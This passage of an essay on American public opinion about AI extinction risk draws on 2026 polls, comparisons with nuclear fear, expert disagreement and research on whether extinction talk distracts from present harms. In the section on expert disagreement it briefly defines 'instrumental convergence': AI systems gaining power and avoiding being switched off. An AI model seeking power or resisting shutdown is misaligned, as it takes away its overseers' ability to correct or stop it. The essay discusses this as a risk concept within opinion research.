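**Visible incidents.** Expectations of nuclear war rose and fell with the news, but worry about extinction from AI had returned to its 2023 level by the spring of 2026 without an event as dramatic as the July attack. The attack was also hard for most people to see because it took place inside computers, and the public learned of it from company statements and technical reports. Nuclear fallout got into children's milk, but few people outside the industry had any contact with Hugging Face.

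Gallup's September poll began on the 1st, less than a week after the reports on the attack, and still almost nobody named technology as the main problem. Fear of extinction may have risen anyway. YouGov could test this by repeating its question, preferably at the same point in a survey of the same length.

AI insiders have perhaps worried more people than the atomic scientists did, but no pollster has asked the same question about extinction just before and just after any of their main warnings.

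Public distrust of the people giving the warnings makes the effect of those warnings harder to predict. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts Amodei may dismiss his essay as advertising for powerful products, or may conclude that the danger must be serious if even a man who sells AI is worried. An experiment could give people the same warning from a company head, a former employee or an academic, and compare their answers.

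**Reassuring agreements.** Like the 1963 treaty, the White House accord lets people think that those in charge have started to deal with the problem. But the treaty also put nuclear tests out of sight, while the accord leaves AI in view as companies continue to release new models. Quinnipiac published its poll a day after the accord's signing, too soon to measure any effect.

Earlier AI agreements offer a weak test of whether agreements reassure the public. American companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. YouGov's figure of 43 percent, from less than three weeks after Bletchley, was only slightly lower than April's, and the larger drop came during the following year. The agreements may have reassured people slowly, but people may equally have lost interest because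 the letters had stopped making news.

Useful AI products do not seem to have calmed people's fears about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that about half of adults used chatbots, many more than in the summer of 2024, and about a quarter used them every day. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited stayed about the same, and worry about extinction rose. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found in August that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. The share who said they were angry about it had risen from 19 to 30 percent since late 2024.

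Users do have a better opinion of AI in other ways. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51 percent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27 percent expected it to be bad. YouGov (2026) found that about 60 percent of people who had never used it expected mostly or entirely negative effects. Optimists are more likely to try AI, so these results don't show that using it reassures people. People can also value some uses of AI and dislike it overall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57 percent expected AI to help medical research, but only 18 percent expected it to have a positive effect on the United States.

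**Expert language.** Like nuclear strategy, AI safety has its own vocabulary, such as "alignment" (making a system pursue human values and interests) and "scalable oversight" (keeping control of systems as they become more capable than people). Although these terms could put people off, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI in the late 2024 survey were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. Some in the first group may overestimate their knowledge, and people who worry about AI may read more about it.

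Technical language could also lead people to leave decisions to specialists while remaining concerned. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops, with the companies that build it in fourth place. The institute campaigns for stricter controls, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but 86 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll also supported independent safety standards. These figures don't show whether plainer language would make people pay more attention.

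**Competing issues.** The evidence is fairly good, but it covers only salience, not belief or worry. Most voters who thought extinction likely used both of their top-issue choices on other issues. Economic problems made up about a third of the answers to Gallup in September 2026, and the war with Iran and the midterm elections were also in the news. Unlike nuclear weapons before Vietnam, AI had never been near the top of the list, so other problems kept it from getting there rather than displacing it. Whether AI would rise if one of those problems went away has not yet been tested.

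AI's nearer harms also compete with extinction for public attention. Seventy-one percent of Americans told Pew in June 2026 that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that the even stronger opposition to data centres (the buildings full of computers that run AI) is largely separate from fear of extinction. If so, a politician can win votes by opposing a local data centre without mentioning extinction.

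### A danger that experts dispute and its makers advertise

After Hiroshima, almost nobody doubted the bomb's power, but people still disagree about whether AI powerful enough to threaten humanity will ever exist. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 54 percent thought AI was already more intelligent than people or at least somewhat likely to become so, 27 percent thought this unlikely, and 19 percent were unsure.

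Experts disagree too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power and avoid being switched off. One participant objected that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought the pressing danger was companies using AI unethically, which is closer to the public's view. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

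Unlike the atomic scientists, AI experts are not always more alarmed than the public. The Next Web (2026) reports that 73 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. Deferring to experts therefore does not clearly give people a reason to worry.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare it instead to electricity and the internet, whose effects spread over decades as people and institutions adapted. They argue that treating AI like a weapon that a few governments must keep from spreading would concentrate power and make society less resilient. Their argument is stronger against copying nuclear policy than against comparing public reactions, because people can lose interest in a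 danger whether it is real or imaginary, and polls can measure that loss of interest in either case.

Other critics call the alarm self-serving. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their smaller competitors. AI companies do have more to gain from claims about their products' power than the atomic scientists had, since most of those scientists had left weapons work and none of them made money selling bombs. But self-interest doesn't explain some of the warnings well. Coxon resigned from his job, and Amodei asked for a slowdown in the business that pays him, though a slowdown could also benefit a company that is already ahead. Because self-interested people can still be right, the warnings have to be judged on evidence other than the speakers' motives.

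### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics argue that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. This is a version of the "finite pool of worry" idea, and the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in 2025. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its present social harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked them to rate their concern about different risks.

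The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), this is evidence against the idea that such headlines distract individuals from present harms, but it doesn't settle how they affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

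YouGov's surveys also suggest, outside an experiment, that worry about extinction does not displace other worries. Between March and June 2025, as worry about extinction rose by six points, the share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45 to 50 percent.

Both results measure worry without requiring people to choose between risks. Participants could rate every risk as very worrying, whereas legislatures and newspapers have limited room. Participants also saw only a few headlines, not months of coverage. The same study could ask people to divide a fixed budget between research on extinction and research on bias. This would show whether people remain equally concerned about present harms when the two compete for money.

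*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. One version holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract people from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the extra investment, which is that ChatGPT's success attracted money and also made people worry about how fast AI was developing. Even if the talk did attract money, some of it could pay for work on present harms.

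Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, as summarised in the anthropomorphism paper, are more concerned with governments. They think influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. The experiments cannot refute this, because officials may neglect a problem that the public still worries about. A better test would count hearings, research grants and enforcement cases on present harms before and after a surge of concern about extinction, and compare the changes with those for subjects the surge did not affect.
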